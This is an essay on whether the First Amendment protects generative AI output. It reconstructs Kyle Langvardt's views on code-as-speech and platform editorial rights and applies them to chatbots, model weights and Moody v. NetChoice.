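# Kyle Langvardt's First Amendment theory and the status of generative AI output

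## The legal question and what Langvardt has written on it

The First Amendment to the United States Constitution forbids the government from abridging the freedom of speech. American courts have not settled whether that rule covers the text, images and sound that generative AI systems such as ChatGPT produce. If it does, a state may have to satisfy some of the hardest tests in constitutional law to restrict what a chatbot tells people. Otherwise, it can regulate chatbots much as it regulates other products.

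The first court to face the question left it open. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother alleged that a chatbot caused her 14-year-old son to kill himself, and the company raised a First Amendment defense. Judge Anne Conway rejected it in May 2025, writing that she was "not prepared to hold that Character.AI's output is speech", as quoted in *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank. She was ruling on a motion to dismiss, early in the lawsuit, and the case then settled without a definitive answer (Lyons, 2026, *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*). Specialists still disagree. In November 2025, three First Amendment experts debated at Vanderbilt Law School whether the Constitution protects AI speech, and how far (Lensing, 2026, *Silicon Speech*).

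Kyle Langvardt has spent about a decade on the related question of how much of what computers do should count as speech. His first papers on technology dealt with digital files for 3D-printing guns. Since 2018 he has written mostly about social media platforms and their power over what users may say, and he co-edited *Media and Society After Technological Disruption* (Cambridge University Press, 2024). He studied philosophy at Earlham College and law at the University of Chicago, practiced for two years at a Chicago firm, and taught in Indiana and Detroit. In 2020 he moved to the University of Nebraska College of Law, which lists him as an associate professor and holder of its Schmid research professorship.

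### How a generative model produces a sentence

Much of the legal dispute depends on who chose the words, so it matters how a language model is made. A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, which the developer sets in stages. First, a training program has the model predict each next word in an enormous body of text and adjusts the weights slightly to give the actual next word a higher probability. Later, the developer adjusts the weights again, using sample answers and ratings of the model's own attempts, to make some kinds of response more likely and others less likely. Developers also write standing instructions for the model and often add filters that block certain requests.

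All of this happens before the user arrives. The user then types a prompt. The system breaks it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. A sampling routine picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text, and the computation starts again with the longer text. An answer is the result of hundreds of these draws. If only two continuations were plausible at each step, an answer of 200 tokens could still come out in 2²⁰⁰ ways, or roughly a 1 followed by 60 zeros. No developer has reviewed those answers in advance. (Most image generators work differently, starting from random noise and removing it step by step to fit the prompt, but there too nobody places the individual pixels.)

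In *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment* (2024), Harvard law professor Cass Sunstein describes a small experiment that shows what the user and ChatGPT each contribute. In April 2023, he asked ChatGPT to write, "for fun", a false advertisement saying that aspirin prevents cancer. It wrote one with testimonials from an invented Susan in Chicago and an invented John in New York. The next day, the same prompt produced a different advertisement, which claimed that aspirin shrinks tumors. That day he also asked for an advertisement falsely claiming that chocolate brownies prevent cancer, and ChatGPT refused.

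Sunstein chose the topic and asked for the falsehood. OpenAI, the developer, had trained the system to decline some requests of this kind, but the training evidently did not catch them all. Nobody chose to include Susan from Chicago. One can describe the advertisement as Sunstein's, because he ordered it, or as OpenAI's, because it built and tuned the machine that wrote it, but each description omits something important.

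### Coverage, protection and scrutiny

Lawyers divide the question of whether something "is protected speech" into two questions. Coverage is whether the First Amendment applies to an activity at all, so that a court must test a law restricting it as a speech restriction. Protection is whether the First Amendment shields covered speech from a particular law under the relevant test. Scrutiny is how demanding that test is.

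A hypothetical state law bars companies from offering the public a chatbot that answers questions about candidates in the thirty days before an election.

If a court decides that the First Amendment does not cover chatbot answers, it will apply rational-basis scrutiny, the default for economic regulation. The state then needs a legitimate aim and a rational connection between the law and that aim. It would almost certainly win, because chatbots sometimes get facts wrong and voters might rely on them.

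If the First Amendment does cover the answers, the court would next ask whether the law is content-based or content-neutral, which is the first question on a checklist for law students in O'Neill's *Speech Clause Overview* (2024). This law singles out a subject, so it is content-based and would usually face strict scrutiny. The state would have to show a compelling interest and a law narrowly tailored to it. Preventing deception in elections may well be a compelling interest. But a court would probably strike down the law because it also blocks accurate answers, including a plain list of who is on the ballot.

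Small changes to the law change the test. If the state instead required every chatbot to go offline from one to five each morning, regardless of topic, the rule would be content-neutral and would ordinarily face intermediate scrutiny. The government would then need an important interest and some care in drafting, but not the least restrictive rule possible. In *The platforms should win the NetChoice content moderation cases—but narrowly*, a piece about state social media laws, Langvardt and Alan Rozenshtein of the University of Minnesota write that the state must avoid burdening speech in a way "substantially broader than necessary to achieve the government's interest". If the state banned only answers critical of the governor, the law would discriminate by viewpoint, which courts treat with the most hostility. Sunstein thinks such a law would be invalid even if it applied only to AI.

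The government can sometimes restrict speech even when the First Amendment covers it. A version of the law that banned only false statements about the date of the election would have a much better chance of being upheld, even in a court that regarded every chatbot answer as speech. Some categories of speech are unprotected no matter who or what produces them. Sunstein lists bribery, extortion, false commercial advertising, criminal solicitation and, within constitutional limits, libel. The First Amendment would not protect his aspirin advertisement if a company ran it in earnest. He cautions that a statute that simply forbade generative AI from producing any unprotected speech might be too vague to enforce, because the body of law it would incorporate is so complicated.

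If courts find that the First Amendment covers AI output, the government can still regulate AI companies, but it must justify the regulation, and for content-based laws that burden is heavy. This is why people who worry about dangerous AI care about what looks like a technical threshold question. Peter Salib, a law professor, argues that effective safety laws must, by technical necessity, limit what AI systems "say", and that these laws would be seriously vulnerable to constitutional challenge if the output were protected speech. Langvardt has an older and different concern, having warned since the mid-2010s that extending coverage to code and data weakens the protection of ordinary speech.

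### Whose speech is it?

There are four candidate answers: the developer, the user, the model itself, and no one.

The case for treating the developer as the speaker rests on choices made before any user enters a prompt. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, a paper from the advocacy group TechFreedom, locates the developer's expression in the selection of training data, the objectives set for the model's behavior, and the guardrails. The James Madison Institute's *AI, Free Speech, and Fitting LLMs Into Existing Law* (2025) gives nearly the same list. Vanderbilt Law School's *Determining Free Speech Rules for AI Algorithms* presents scholarship that goes further and describes AI algorithms, including large language models, as agents of human expression. But these general choices are hard to connect to a particular sentence of output. OpenAI's decision that ChatGPT should refuse to write libel looks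 like a decision about what message to exclude, but it is harder to find such a decision behind the claim that aspirin shrinks tumors. Austin and Levy (2025), in *Speech Certainty*, propose that a person speaks only if he knows what he said at the time he said it. Their test would ordinarily exclude a particular output from the developer's speech, because the developer does not know what its model has just told the user.

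Users are in a better position in one respect, because they know what they asked for. Someone who dictates the plot, tone and length of a story and then revises the draft six times has made many expressive choices, meaning decisions by a human being with First Amendment rights about what message to convey or exclude, while someone who asks for the capital of Mongolia has made very few. Salib's *AI outputs are not protected speech* (2024) argues that the user is ordinarily not the speaker, because a machine's answer to a question is no more the asker's speech than another person's answer would be. A user who posts the output, however, is plainly communicating something, whoever first composed it. If a user posts a libelous chatbot answer about a neighbor, Sunstein would treat the user like a journalist who repeats another journalist's libel, and would ask whether the user knew the statement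 was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

Few people argue that an AI model itself holds rights. Sunstein considers the question unanswered, though he concedes that it is tempting to class AI with vacuum cleaners, which have no rights. In *Intentionally Unintentional*, Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025) argue that models have no intentions and that their output is therefore not speech under existing precedent.

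The fourth answer is that the output is no one's speech. Salib reaches this position by eliminating the other three, and Atkinson and his colleagues reach it from the absence of intention. The four answers are not exclusive, however, and different answers may fit different outputs. At a Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026) panel, Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center said that some of what developers do in building chatbots is expressive and that there is "no extreme answer". That seems right to the extent that a guardrail against libel, a heavily revised short story and a one-line factual answer involve different amounts of human choice.

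A listener right is an audience's constitutional interest in receiving information and ideas, whoever or whatever produced them. The EFF, a digital-rights organization, cites the possibility of a government ban on chatbots that criticize the administration as a reason to apply the First Amendment to chatbot output. Such a ban would keep ideas from the public whether or not the chatbot or its developer had a right to express them. *The Listener's First Amendment*, an essay on chatbot liability, notes that the Supreme Court has upheld audiences' interests in cases that did not depend on the speaker having a First Amendment claim. The speakers in those cases were human, though, and Sunstein calls it an open question whether the right extends to people who want to read something from an AI. Atkinson and colleagues say it does not, because a right to receive speech presupposes that there is speech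 to receive. The central question is whether the listener's right derives from a speaker's right or exists independently.

The choice between a developer's right and a listener's has practical consequences. Under the imaginary election law, both the company and the voter lose something, so either theory would bring the First Amendment into play. But a law that required developers to get a state agency's approval for their choice of training data would interfere directly with the decisions that Barthold regards as expressive. Whether it also interfered with a listener's interest would depend on how much, if at all, it changed the answers people got.

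### What Langvardt has written

Langvardt's relevant publications run from 2015 to 2025. The descriptions of those published up to 2019 follow the summaries in his CV, which the University of Nebraska College of Law hosts.

- *The Replicator and the First Amendment* (2015): a warning against a constitutional "freedom to manufacture" resting on the claim that blueprints for 3D-printable objects are speech.
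- *The Doctrinal Toll of "Information as Speech"* (2016): a critique of the theory that anything that conveys information, including code and data, is speech.
- *Remarks on 3D Printing, Free Speech, and Lochner* (2016): a comparison with the early twentieth-century period when the Supreme Court used the Constitution to strike down ordinary economic regulation.
- *Regulating Online Content Moderation* (2018): a proposal for legislation to bring platforms' moderation closer to free speech norms.
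- *A New Deal for the Online Public Sphere* (2019): a survey of what platforms do to public debate, with suggestions for how doctrine should adapt.
- *Regulating Habit-Forming Technology* (2019): strategies for regulating addictive software design, and the First Amendment objections to them.
- *Four Modes of Speech Protection for Algorithms* (2020): a book chapter on whether, and when, the First Amendment should protect algorithms from regulation.
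- *Platform Speech Governance and the First Amendment* (2020): the first full statement of his user-centered approach, which judges regulation of the dominant platforms' content policies by its effects on users' speech.
- *Can the First Amendment Scale?* (2021): an argument that the freedom courts give newspaper editors works badly for companies handling millions of items a day.
- *On "Confetti Regulation"* (2022): an essay on investment apps that resemble slot machines, and on the First Amendment fight regulators would invite by attacking their design.
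- *Beyond the Editorial Analogy* (2024): a short article with Rozenshtein in *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, on the future of the First Amendment on the internet.
- *The platforms should win the NetChoice content moderation cases—but narrowly* (2024): the piece with Rozenshtein quoted above, written shortly before the Supreme Court heard the two cases.
- *Beyond the Editorial Analogy* (2025): a longer article with Rozenshtein in the *Journal of Free Speech Law*, with the same main title as the 2024 piece, on the Court's decision in those cases, *Moody v. NetChoice*. It urges judges to look at practical effects on users' communications, in the summary by the University of Nebraska College of Law.

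None of these works is about the output of generative models, and a search found no other writing by Langvardt that is. The 2020 chapter comes closest. One of the four arguments he evaluates in it is that algorithms deserve protection because they "utter speech", which is similar to the claim people now make about chatbots. But the chapter is about algorithms in general, and it appeared in October 2020, two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

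His public talks add little. A 2020 podcast, Rozenshtein, Langvardt and Patja's *Kyle Langvardt on Platform Speech and the First Amendment*, is about platforms. In September 2026 he sat on a panel about AI's effects on privacy, government surveillance and free speech, at a symposium whose program appears in Nebraska Law Review's *The Future of Civil Liberties in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The program lists the panel's topic but doesn't summarize anyone's views, so it is evidence that he is engaged with the subject but not of what he thinks about it.

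The public lists of his work also have gaps. The CV ends around 2020, and the law school's biography mentions a recent paper in the *Yale Journal of Law and Technology* without giving its title. He may well have expressed a view on chatbots in a talk or an unlisted draft. On the available record, though, a reader has to construct his position on generative AI from his arguments about code and platforms. The following sections present those arguments as his and note where they are extended to generative models.

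## Langvardt on code, data and algorithms as speech

Langvardt made his main argument about technology and speech in *The Doctrinal Toll of "Information as Speech"* (2016). The quoted phrase comes from *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law restricting the sale of records that showed which drugs each doctor prescribed. Justice Anthony Kennedy referred in that decision to "the rule that information is speech". In his CV, Langvardt (2020) says that rule invites opportunistic claims by anyone who deals in data or software.

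In Langvardt's account, a company that relies on code for its business challenges a regulation by claiming that code is speech. Courts have mostly agreed since the 1990s that it is, so in principle they must apply the same strict tests that protect books and newspapers. Those tests would make it very hard to regulate digital currencies, synthetic biology or 3D printing. Judges will not accept that result, so they continue to treat code as speech but weaken the test. The weaker test then stays in the case law, where a government can cite it in an ordinary speech case. Langvardt therefore thinks these lawsuits pose little real risk to economic regulation, but he fears they will make free speech law weaker and less clear.

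Whether treating code as speech leads to strict scrutiny depends on how the Supreme Court treats content. In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), a case about roadside signs, the Court held that a law whose application depends on a message's content gets strict scrutiny even if the legislature had an innocent motive. In *Remarks on 3D Printing, Free Speech, and Lochner* (2016), Langvardt applies that rule to design files. A law that lets people share files for Yoda figurines but not for guns depends on what the files contain. Ashutosh Bhagwat independently reaches a similar diagnosis in *When Speech Is Not "Speech"*. He argues that the Court has defined speech broadly and recognized few categories of low-value speech, and that this combination is unsustainable because the Court insists on strict scrutiny for content-based laws.

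Langvardt imagines the Consumer Product Safety Commission recalling a 3D-printable baby's pacifier and ordering websites to take down the file, on weak evidence of danger. For a pacifier sold in a shop, that evidence would probably be enough, since courts rarely second-guess product regulation. But if a court treats the file as speech and rigorously applies First Amendment scrutiny, the recall fails. He compares this to the *Lochner* period, when courts struck down wage and price laws.

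Langvardt proposes that courts stop treating code as speech merely because people can read it. A person could still invoke the First Amendment when using code to express something, but courts would not presume that anyone was doing so, and laws regulating everyday software would get rational-basis scrutiny. One objection is that judges would have to decide case by case who is speaking. Langvardt replies that they already do. No judge would take seriously a driver's claim that going 76 miles per hour on the Fourth of July is a tribute to 1776, for example, and Langvardt calls such decisions "trivially easy".

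### The code cases

The case law began in the 1990s, when three people sued over a State Department rule that required permission to send encryption software abroad. The rule also covered the software's source code, the form of a program that humans write and read.

Philip Karn wanted to export a cryptography textbook with a diskette of code from the book. A federal district court called his First Amendment claim "meritless" in 1996. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, wanted to present a paper on an encryption algorithm and the code for it, and in 1999 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for him. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption code on his website for teaching. The Sixth Circuit held in 2000 that source code is protected because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but it sent the case back to the lower court to apply intermediate scrutiny. The government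 then relaxed the export rules, and no court decided whether Junger should win.

*Bernstein* is the most famous of these rulings, and people often overstate it. In *Crypto's First Amendment Hustle* (*Yale Journal of Law and Technology*, 2023), Langvardt points out that the judges stressed how narrow their holding was and said that much software is surely not expressive. They objected to the export rules because the government was trying to stop the spread of scientific ideas, and they thought it could regulate encryption products more freely. The Ninth Circuit later withdrew the opinion when it agreed to rehear the case, so the ruling is not binding precedent.

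*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) is more typical of what followed. Film studios sued a magazine publisher who had posted a program for unlocking copy-protected DVDs. The Second Circuit agreed that code can be speech, but it upheld the ban on distributing the program under intermediate scrutiny because Congress had targeted what the program did. *Corley* still widened the category of speech. *How Speech Lost Its Voice* describes it as a precedent for treating 3D printer files, receipts and databases as speech.

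In 2016, Langvardt counted eight opinions holding that the code in dispute was speech. The challengers had won two, *Bernstein* and *Junger*. Both involved academics who wanted to teach or publish, so the judges had little need for a theory of code to see a free speech problem. In 2023, he reported that the government had won all nine cases that had gone beyond the pleadings since 2000. This is strong evidence that courts do not give code the protection they give books, though the count slightly overstates the government's success. Both of the gun cases among the nine are preliminary rulings, in which a judge only predicted who was likely to win, and the appeals court in one of them declined to decide whether the files were speech.

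The cases are weaker evidence for the claim that diluted tests come back to harm ordinary speech. In 2016 Langvardt's main example was the "secondary effects" doctrine, which lets a court treat a content-based law as neutral if the government's real concern is side effects such as crime. Judges developed it in cases about adult entertainment. *Reed* seemed to have ended it, but a month later a federal judge in Texas used it to uphold restrictions on printable guns. So a weak test did spread from one marginal kind of speech to another. Langvardt's theory requires it to spread further, to political speech, and none of the code cases he counts shows that happening. The same cases could also be read more charitably, as judges recognizing that a law against unlocking DVDs is aimed at access to DVDs rather than at expression.

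### Printable guns and cryptocurrency

In his work on 3D printing, Langvardt argues that regulators cannot leave the files used to print goods alone. Governments usually regulate products through manufacturers, distributors and shops. If people print goods at home, those businesses are no longer involved, and the file is the only thing a regulator can still practically control. In 2013, Philadelphia banned unlicensed people from printing guns but did not restrict the files, and Langvardt doubts that the police could enforce such a law once printers are common. He concedes that determined people will always find the files, but thinks it is enough for a regulation to make violations more difficult, as copyright enforcement did with music piracy.

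Langvardt divides the internet into a library and a mall. The library holds news, entertainment and personal messages, and the First Amendment applies there in the usual way. He puts buying a hammer on Amazon in the mall, along with buying a hammer's design file for $2.99 and printing it at home. Defense Distributed, a company that posted gun files, argued that they were "expressive content about the right to keep and bear arms". Langvardt describes them as long lists of coordinates. On Tech Refactored, a University of Nebraska podcast, he called such arguments "kind of crazy".

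The cryptocurrency article covers claims that are, if anything, bolder. New York imposed a two-year moratorium on a form of cryptocurrency mining in which computers compete to solve puzzles to secure the transaction record. One attorney argued that this was a content-based speech restriction because it burdened miners based on the data they publish, namely the puzzle solutions. Langvardt answers that a moratorium on puzzle-solving doesn't raise the obvious alarm about censorship that a special tax on forbidden books would. The government wants to control what the machines do, and any effect on expression is incidental.

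He expects such arguments to lose in court, but he thinks they are profitable anyway. They help sell cryptocurrency to small investors as a form of resistance to censorship. They also give industry lawyers a reason to ask for narrow readings of regulators' powers, because judges sometimes interpret a statute narrowly to avoid a constitutional question, and sometimes require clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides a major matter. In 2016 he saw little danger to regulation itself, but by 2023 he thought even losing arguments interfered with tax collection and the fight against financial crime. He wants courts and agencies to rebut them at every opportunity, in language ordinary investors can follow.

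### Four arguments for protecting algorithms

*Four Modes of Speech Protection for Algorithms*, the 2020 chapter, separates claims that the code cases tend to run together. The chapter is behind a paywall, and the public summary and Langvardt's CV name the four arguments without giving his verdict on any of them. Here they are as Langvardt words them in the CV, each with an illustration that is not his:

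- Algorithms "utter speech". A program turns the day's baseball scores into short news reports, and its owner claims that the reports are speech.
- Algorithms "are speech". A cryptographer publishes source code so that other cryptographers can study the method.
- Algorithms can serve as "props or illustrations in support of speech". A lecturer runs a hiring program on stage to show that it ranks identical applicants differently.
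- Algorithms are "communications technologies". A government bans a messaging app, and its users lose a way of talking to one another.

According to the summary, these forms of protection have "little if anything to do with one another". For example, the messaging ban burdens users even if none of them has seen the app's code, and the baseball reports could be speech even if the program that wrote them is not. A court that rejects the idea that code is speech has therefore not decided whether a chatbot's answers are speech.

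### Bambauer's climate records

In *Is Data Speech?* (2014), law professor Jane Bambauer argues against excluding data from the First Amendment by considering a law that orders the destruction of automatically recorded climate data. No human wrote the data, but the law looks like censorship because its effect is to stop people from learning something. She concludes that data is speech for practical purposes. She and Derek Bambauer later extended the argument into a general defense of broad First Amendment coverage. According to the conference notes in *First Amendment Theory and Coverage* (2016), they define information as signals between a sender and a receiver that are or could be useful, and they present their position as politically neutral.

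Langvardt's 2016 proposal handles part of this case easily. A climate scientist who publishes the records is speaking, and a state that punished her would have to satisfy the usual strict tests. But if the records are on a university server and nobody has used them yet, a court following his proposal would not presume that anyone was expressing anything. It would apply rational-basis scrutiny, which the state would satisfy by saying that storage is expensive, and the records would be lost.

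His reading of *Bernstein* gives a better answer. On that reading, the government was at fault because it aimed to block the flow of scientific ideas in any form. An order to destroy climate records would be wrong for the same reason. Bambauer also thinks courts should examine the government's motive when it is unclear whether the First Amendment applies, so the two are closer than they seem from their slogans. Both could condemn the order without deciding that every thermometer reading is speech.

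They would still disagree about a legislature that hides its motive. A court that regards data as speech requires the state to prove its claim about storage costs, while a court applying rational-basis scrutiny usually accepts it. Bambauer's argument refutes a rule that speech must have a human author, but Langvardt doesn't propose that rule for code. The argument does count against his assurance that judges will find these questions trivially easy.

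### Model weights and output

None of Langvardt's known work takes up generative AI, so applying his reasoning to it is an inference. Weights are the easier half.

Suppose Congress barred companies from posting the weights of their most capable models for anyone to download. A challenger would cite *Junger* and argue that researchers use weights to exchange ideas about AI. The argument has some merit, because scientists study published weights and share modified versions. But nobody reads billions of numbers the way a cryptographer reads Bernstein's code. Most people download weights to run the model, much as they would download the hammer to print it. Under Langvardt's proposal, courts would apply rational-basis scrutiny to the law. Under the approach they have actually taken to code, they would probably apply intermediate scrutiny, and the government would probably win. The answer would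 change if Congress acted to keep scientists from learning how models work, because that kind of purpose decided *Bernstein*.

His argument about files also applies to model weights. Once the weights are public, anyone with enough computing power can run the model at home, and the regulator can no longer act through a company that stands between it and the user.

Output is a harder case because people read it. Langvardt offers a test that seems to favor First Amendment coverage. Discussing *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Supreme Court protected violent video games, he asks the reader to imagine that the games ran on magic instead of computers. He says the free speech stakes would be exactly the same, so the technology doesn't matter. By that test, a chatbot's essay about the governor should not lose protection merely because a computer produced it from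 unprotected weights.

However, his thought experiment removes the computers but keeps the game designers, who wrote the characters, dialogue and plot that the Court relied on. A chatbot's essay may have no comparable human author. Langvardt does not say in his writing on code whether that matters, but Salib thinks it matters a great deal.

Writing about gun files on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, Eugene Volokh distinguishes communicating knowledge to people, which the First Amendment protects, from distributing a mechanism that makes the gun, which it might protect less. Under this distinction, chemistry textbooks are protected even though they can help someone build a bomb. Volokh admits that many people might find the distinction "gossamer", but it does separate a model's weights, which are a mechanism, from a chatbot's written explanation of how to synthesize a drug. Langvardt might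 give that explanation less protection. He suspects that governments tolerated drug recipes and bomb manuals mainly because policing them was expensive and ineffective. If he is right, that tolerance may end when a few large companies answer most people's questions, because a regulator can supervise a few companies cheaply.

Some output consists of words but serves only to trigger an action. In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Vartuli* (2000), the Second Circuit considered software that told customers when to buy and sell. The customers were meant to obey its instructions mechanically, so the court treated the words as triggers and gave them no First Amendment protection. In 2020 Langvardt was planning an article, *Speech and Control*, that would generalize this point and argue against protecting purely "control-oriented communications", such as the messages that keep a supply chain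 running. On that view, an AI agent's order to a warehouse for more stock would not be speech, even if the same model had also written the essay about the governor.

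## Developers as editors, and Langvardt's turn to the user

An AI company that cannot defend its model as code can still claim to be an editor. The claim goes back to *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law requiring newspapers that criticized a political candidate to print the candidate's reply. An editor who decides what goes into the paper is speaking, even if other people wrote the articles. Social media companies use the editorial analogy to argue that they do the same when they remove, rank and recommend posts. AI companies can extend the analogy by arguing that, although their employees didn't write the chatbot's answer, they chose what the model learned from and what it should refuse to say.

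### What *Moody* decided

In 2021, Texas barred large platforms from restricting posts because of their viewpoint. Florida barred most moderation of "journalistic enterprises" and of posts by or about candidates during a campaign. NetChoice, a Silicon Valley trade group, challenged both laws, and two federal appeals courts disagreed about whether platforms are like editors. The Eleventh Circuit treated them as editors and ruled against Florida. The Fifth Circuit upheld the Texas law. According to the summary in the US Supreme Court's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC*, the Fifth Circuit held that moderation is "not speech" at all and that, even if it were, Texas could regulate it to protect a diversity of ideas.

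In July 2024 the Supreme Court sent both cases back without deciding whether either law was constitutional. NetChoice had brought facial challenges, which ask a court to strike down a whole law rather than one application of it. Langvardt and Rozenshtein (2024), in *Moody v. NetChoice is a Blow to Silicon Valley's Litigation Strategy*, explain that this was a problem because a facial challenge succeeds only if a law's unconstitutional applications are substantial relative to its legitimate ones. The lower courts had looked only at the big platforms' main feeds. Nobody had worked out whether the laws reached Gmail, WhatsApp, Etsy or Uber, or whether they constitutionally could.

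Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion still discussed the merits. She treated moderation of the main feeds as protected editorial discretion and indicated that at least the Texas law should fail as applied to those feeds. Justice Samuel Alito dismissed this part as "nonbinding dicta", remarks not needed for the result. Langvardt and Rozenshtein agree with him. *A New Approach to Understanding Content Moderation*, The Regulatory Review's summary of their 2025 article *Beyond the Editorial Analogy*, reports their view that the only binding part of *Moody* is the order returning the cases for a fuller analysis. AEI points out that five other justices joined Kagan's statement. *SCOTUS Moody Ruling a Win for Online Platforms* (2024), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, adds that one of the five, Ketanji Brown Jackson, did not join every part of the opinion.

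A lower court would be rash to ignore what a majority of justices said about Facebook's main feed, however those statements are labeled. But the majority opinion is a poor guide to other products. Langvardt and Rozenshtein count five justices, in three separate concurrences, who were skeptical of broad editorial rights for platforms. Kagan herself wrote that curating a feed and transmitting direct messages might "involve different levels of editorial choice", in a passage that The Volokh Conspiracy reproduces. JOLT Digest, a Harvard technology law publication, notes that the Court expressly left undecided how to treat feeds that respond only to how users behave.

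### Barrett's question about AI tools

Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined Kagan's opinion but wrote separately about how much a company can leave to a machine and still be an editor. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Four Justices in Netchoice Flag Question Whether First Amendment Protects AI-Curated Materials* gives the text of her concurrence. She wrote that if a platform's staff decide to remove posts promoting a certain candidate and build an algorithm to find them, the First Amendment protects that decision, even if the algorithm does most of the deleting. She was less sure that the First Amendment protects an algorithm that shows each user more of what they engaged with before.

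Barrett then asked whether a human being with First Amendment rights has made an expressive choice if platform owners "hand the reins to an AI tool", tell it to remove "hateful" posts, and a language model works out what is hateful. She left the question open. Alito, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch, raised a similar doubt and quoted a remark that even the people who build such systems don't really understand their decisions. In the podcast episode *Barrett's Moody Concurrence*, Barthold calls her reasoning "wholly wrong" and argues that the First Amendment protects algorithms and AI.

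Barrett was writing about software that removes other people's posts, not software that generates text, but her examples can still help classify chatbots. A developer that writes a rule against praising a particular candidate is like the staff with their algorithm, because people chose the message to exclude and the software carries out their choice. A developer that tells its model to be "helpful" and leaves the rest to training is close to her example of owners who hand the reins to an AI tool. A companion chatbot tuned to keep people talking resembles the feed that follows past engagement. A company may do all three in one product, so whether the developer is an editor may have no single answer even for one chatbot.

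### From the editor to the user

Langvardt reached a similar conclusion about platforms before *Moody*. In the 2020 paper that set out his user-centered approach, he argued that the editorial view turns a guarantee of free speech into a mandate for a few corporate heads to rule public discourse. He wanted courts to look at a law's effects on users' speech instead.

Langvardt acknowledged that this would be a significant change. First Amendment law rests on the assumption that public debate can mostly regulate itself, and he doubted that this holds on platforms where advertising revenue depends on posts going viral. He hoped that legislators would find content-neutral ways to slow online speech down. At worst, he wrote, courts might have to consider how far to weaken the traditional guarantees. This concession is awkward because he had warned for years that claims about code would dilute free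 speech law.

Langvardt's 2025 article with Rozenshtein turns the idea into a test. According to The Regulatory Review, they object to the analogy between platforms and editors because moderation includes different acts, such as removing a post, suspending an account and moving a video down a feed. A court that must decide whether the platform is an editor has to treat these acts alike. An earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute made a related objection to the "near-automatic application" of the analogy and urged courts to consider the purpose of free speech law instead.

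Langvardt and Rozenshtein would have courts weigh, case by case, the burden a law puts on expression against the government's reason for it. They consider the interests of platforms, the users who post, and the public that reads. A platform's interest varies with its size and how it presents itself, so a small site devoted to one viewpoint has a stronger claim than a huge one that presents itself as a public square. Users have an interest in access to the places where people now talk. The public has an interest in worthwhile discussion, which includes not having its attention diverted by hate speech and disinformation.

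A government could abuse that last interest most easily. A state that wanted to ban an unwelcome claim about a vaccine would say it was protecting readers from disinformation. The test is safe only if courts also keep the existing rule against viewpoint discrimination. Langvardt and Rozenshtein seem alert to this danger. In their piece written before the *Moody* argument, they reject unlimited state power over platforms as firmly as unlimited editorial rights.

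That earlier piece also illustrates the method. Langvardt and Rozenshtein imagine a platform that carries news of an incident of ethnic violence. Under the Texas law, it would also have to carry posts denying or celebrating the incident, and keep selling advertisements next to them. Advertisers would leave. The platform's cheapest response would be to suppress the whole subject, including true reports, which the law would allow because it is neutral between viewpoints. They compare this to Meta's decision to prohibit news articles on its platforms in Canada when the country made platforms pay for links to news.

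Florida's law would hurt users in a different way, because it appeared to stop a platform from hiding a candidate's posts even from a user who had blocked the candidate, and its definition of a journalistic enterprise was loose enough to cover Pornhub. So both laws fail, although Langvardt and Rozenshtein consider the states' goals compelling in principle and the platforms' speech interest weak. They would accept a narrower law that only barred platforms from suspending a candidate's account during a campaign. They also think a neutrality rule might survive if it let platforms remove apparent lies and the kinds of content that reliably drive advertisers away.

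This is a good way to find out what is wrong with a law, but it depends on judges predicting how companies will react, and the Canadian example is one of the few where we know how they reacted. It is also a proposal, not a description of what courts do. Balkinization's *Moody v. NetChoice* (2025) observes that users' free speech interests play "little to no role" in the Court's analysis.

The Regulatory Review's account of the 2025 article mentions AI only in describing Alito's doubts about automated moderation. A July 2024 piece on *Moody* by the same authors mentions Barrett's point about feeds based on past engagement but not her question about AI tools.

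### Do training data and guardrails make a developer an editor?

Barthold claims that developers express themselves through training data and guardrails, which in effect compares them to editors. Langvardt has not replied, so this section applies his reasoning about platforms to AI companies.

Part of that reasoning applies well to generative AI. Picking training data, rating sample answers and blocking requests for libel are different activities, just as removing a post differs from ranking a video. A court could find that a guardrail is expressive without concluding that every sentence the model produces is. The developer's interest would also vary with the product. A church that trains a chatbot to answer from its own doctrine has a strong claim to the chatbot's output, stronger than that of a company that sells a general-purpose assistant to the public.

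If Texas extended its rule to chatbots and forbade them to favor any viewpoint, Barthold would say that the law overrides the developer's editorial choices. Under Langvardt's theory, the law would fail because of its effects on users, whether or not it overrides those choices. The easiest way for the developer to comply would be to have the chatbot refuse to discuss abortion or immigration at all, and users would lose the accurate answers along with the slanted ones.

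The two approaches lead to different conclusions about a law that requires developers to let users turn off a chatbot's flattery. On the editorial view, the developer has a serious objection because the state has interfered with its choice of tone. On Langvardt's view, the law is probably constitutional because users gain control over what they read and lose nothing. EPIC's *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class of Online Platform Company Activities as Protected Expression* suggests that even *Moody* may allow design rules that give users more control over their feeds.

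His reasoning does not fully answer Barthold, however. Much of the case for looking past the platform rests on protecting other people's speech, which Facebook suppresses when it deletes a post. A developer that trains a chatbot not to praise a dictator may deprive the user of information, but it does not stop a third party from speaking to that user. In that respect, an AI company resembles a newspaper more than Facebook does.

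TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) says that the strongest argument for protection "begins on the listener's side", with the public's right to information, so Barthold's case does not depend on the developer. He and Langvardt both end up focusing on the user, though they would disagree sharply about how far the state may intervene.

*Moody*'s procedural holding could matter more to AI companies than any of this. Langvardt and Rozenshtein argue that when a technology company wins a challenge to one application of a law, it is protected only until its product changes. AI developers now replace their models every few months or faster, so a company that persuaded a court that one chatbot was expressive might have to argue the point again for the next one.

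### Addictive design

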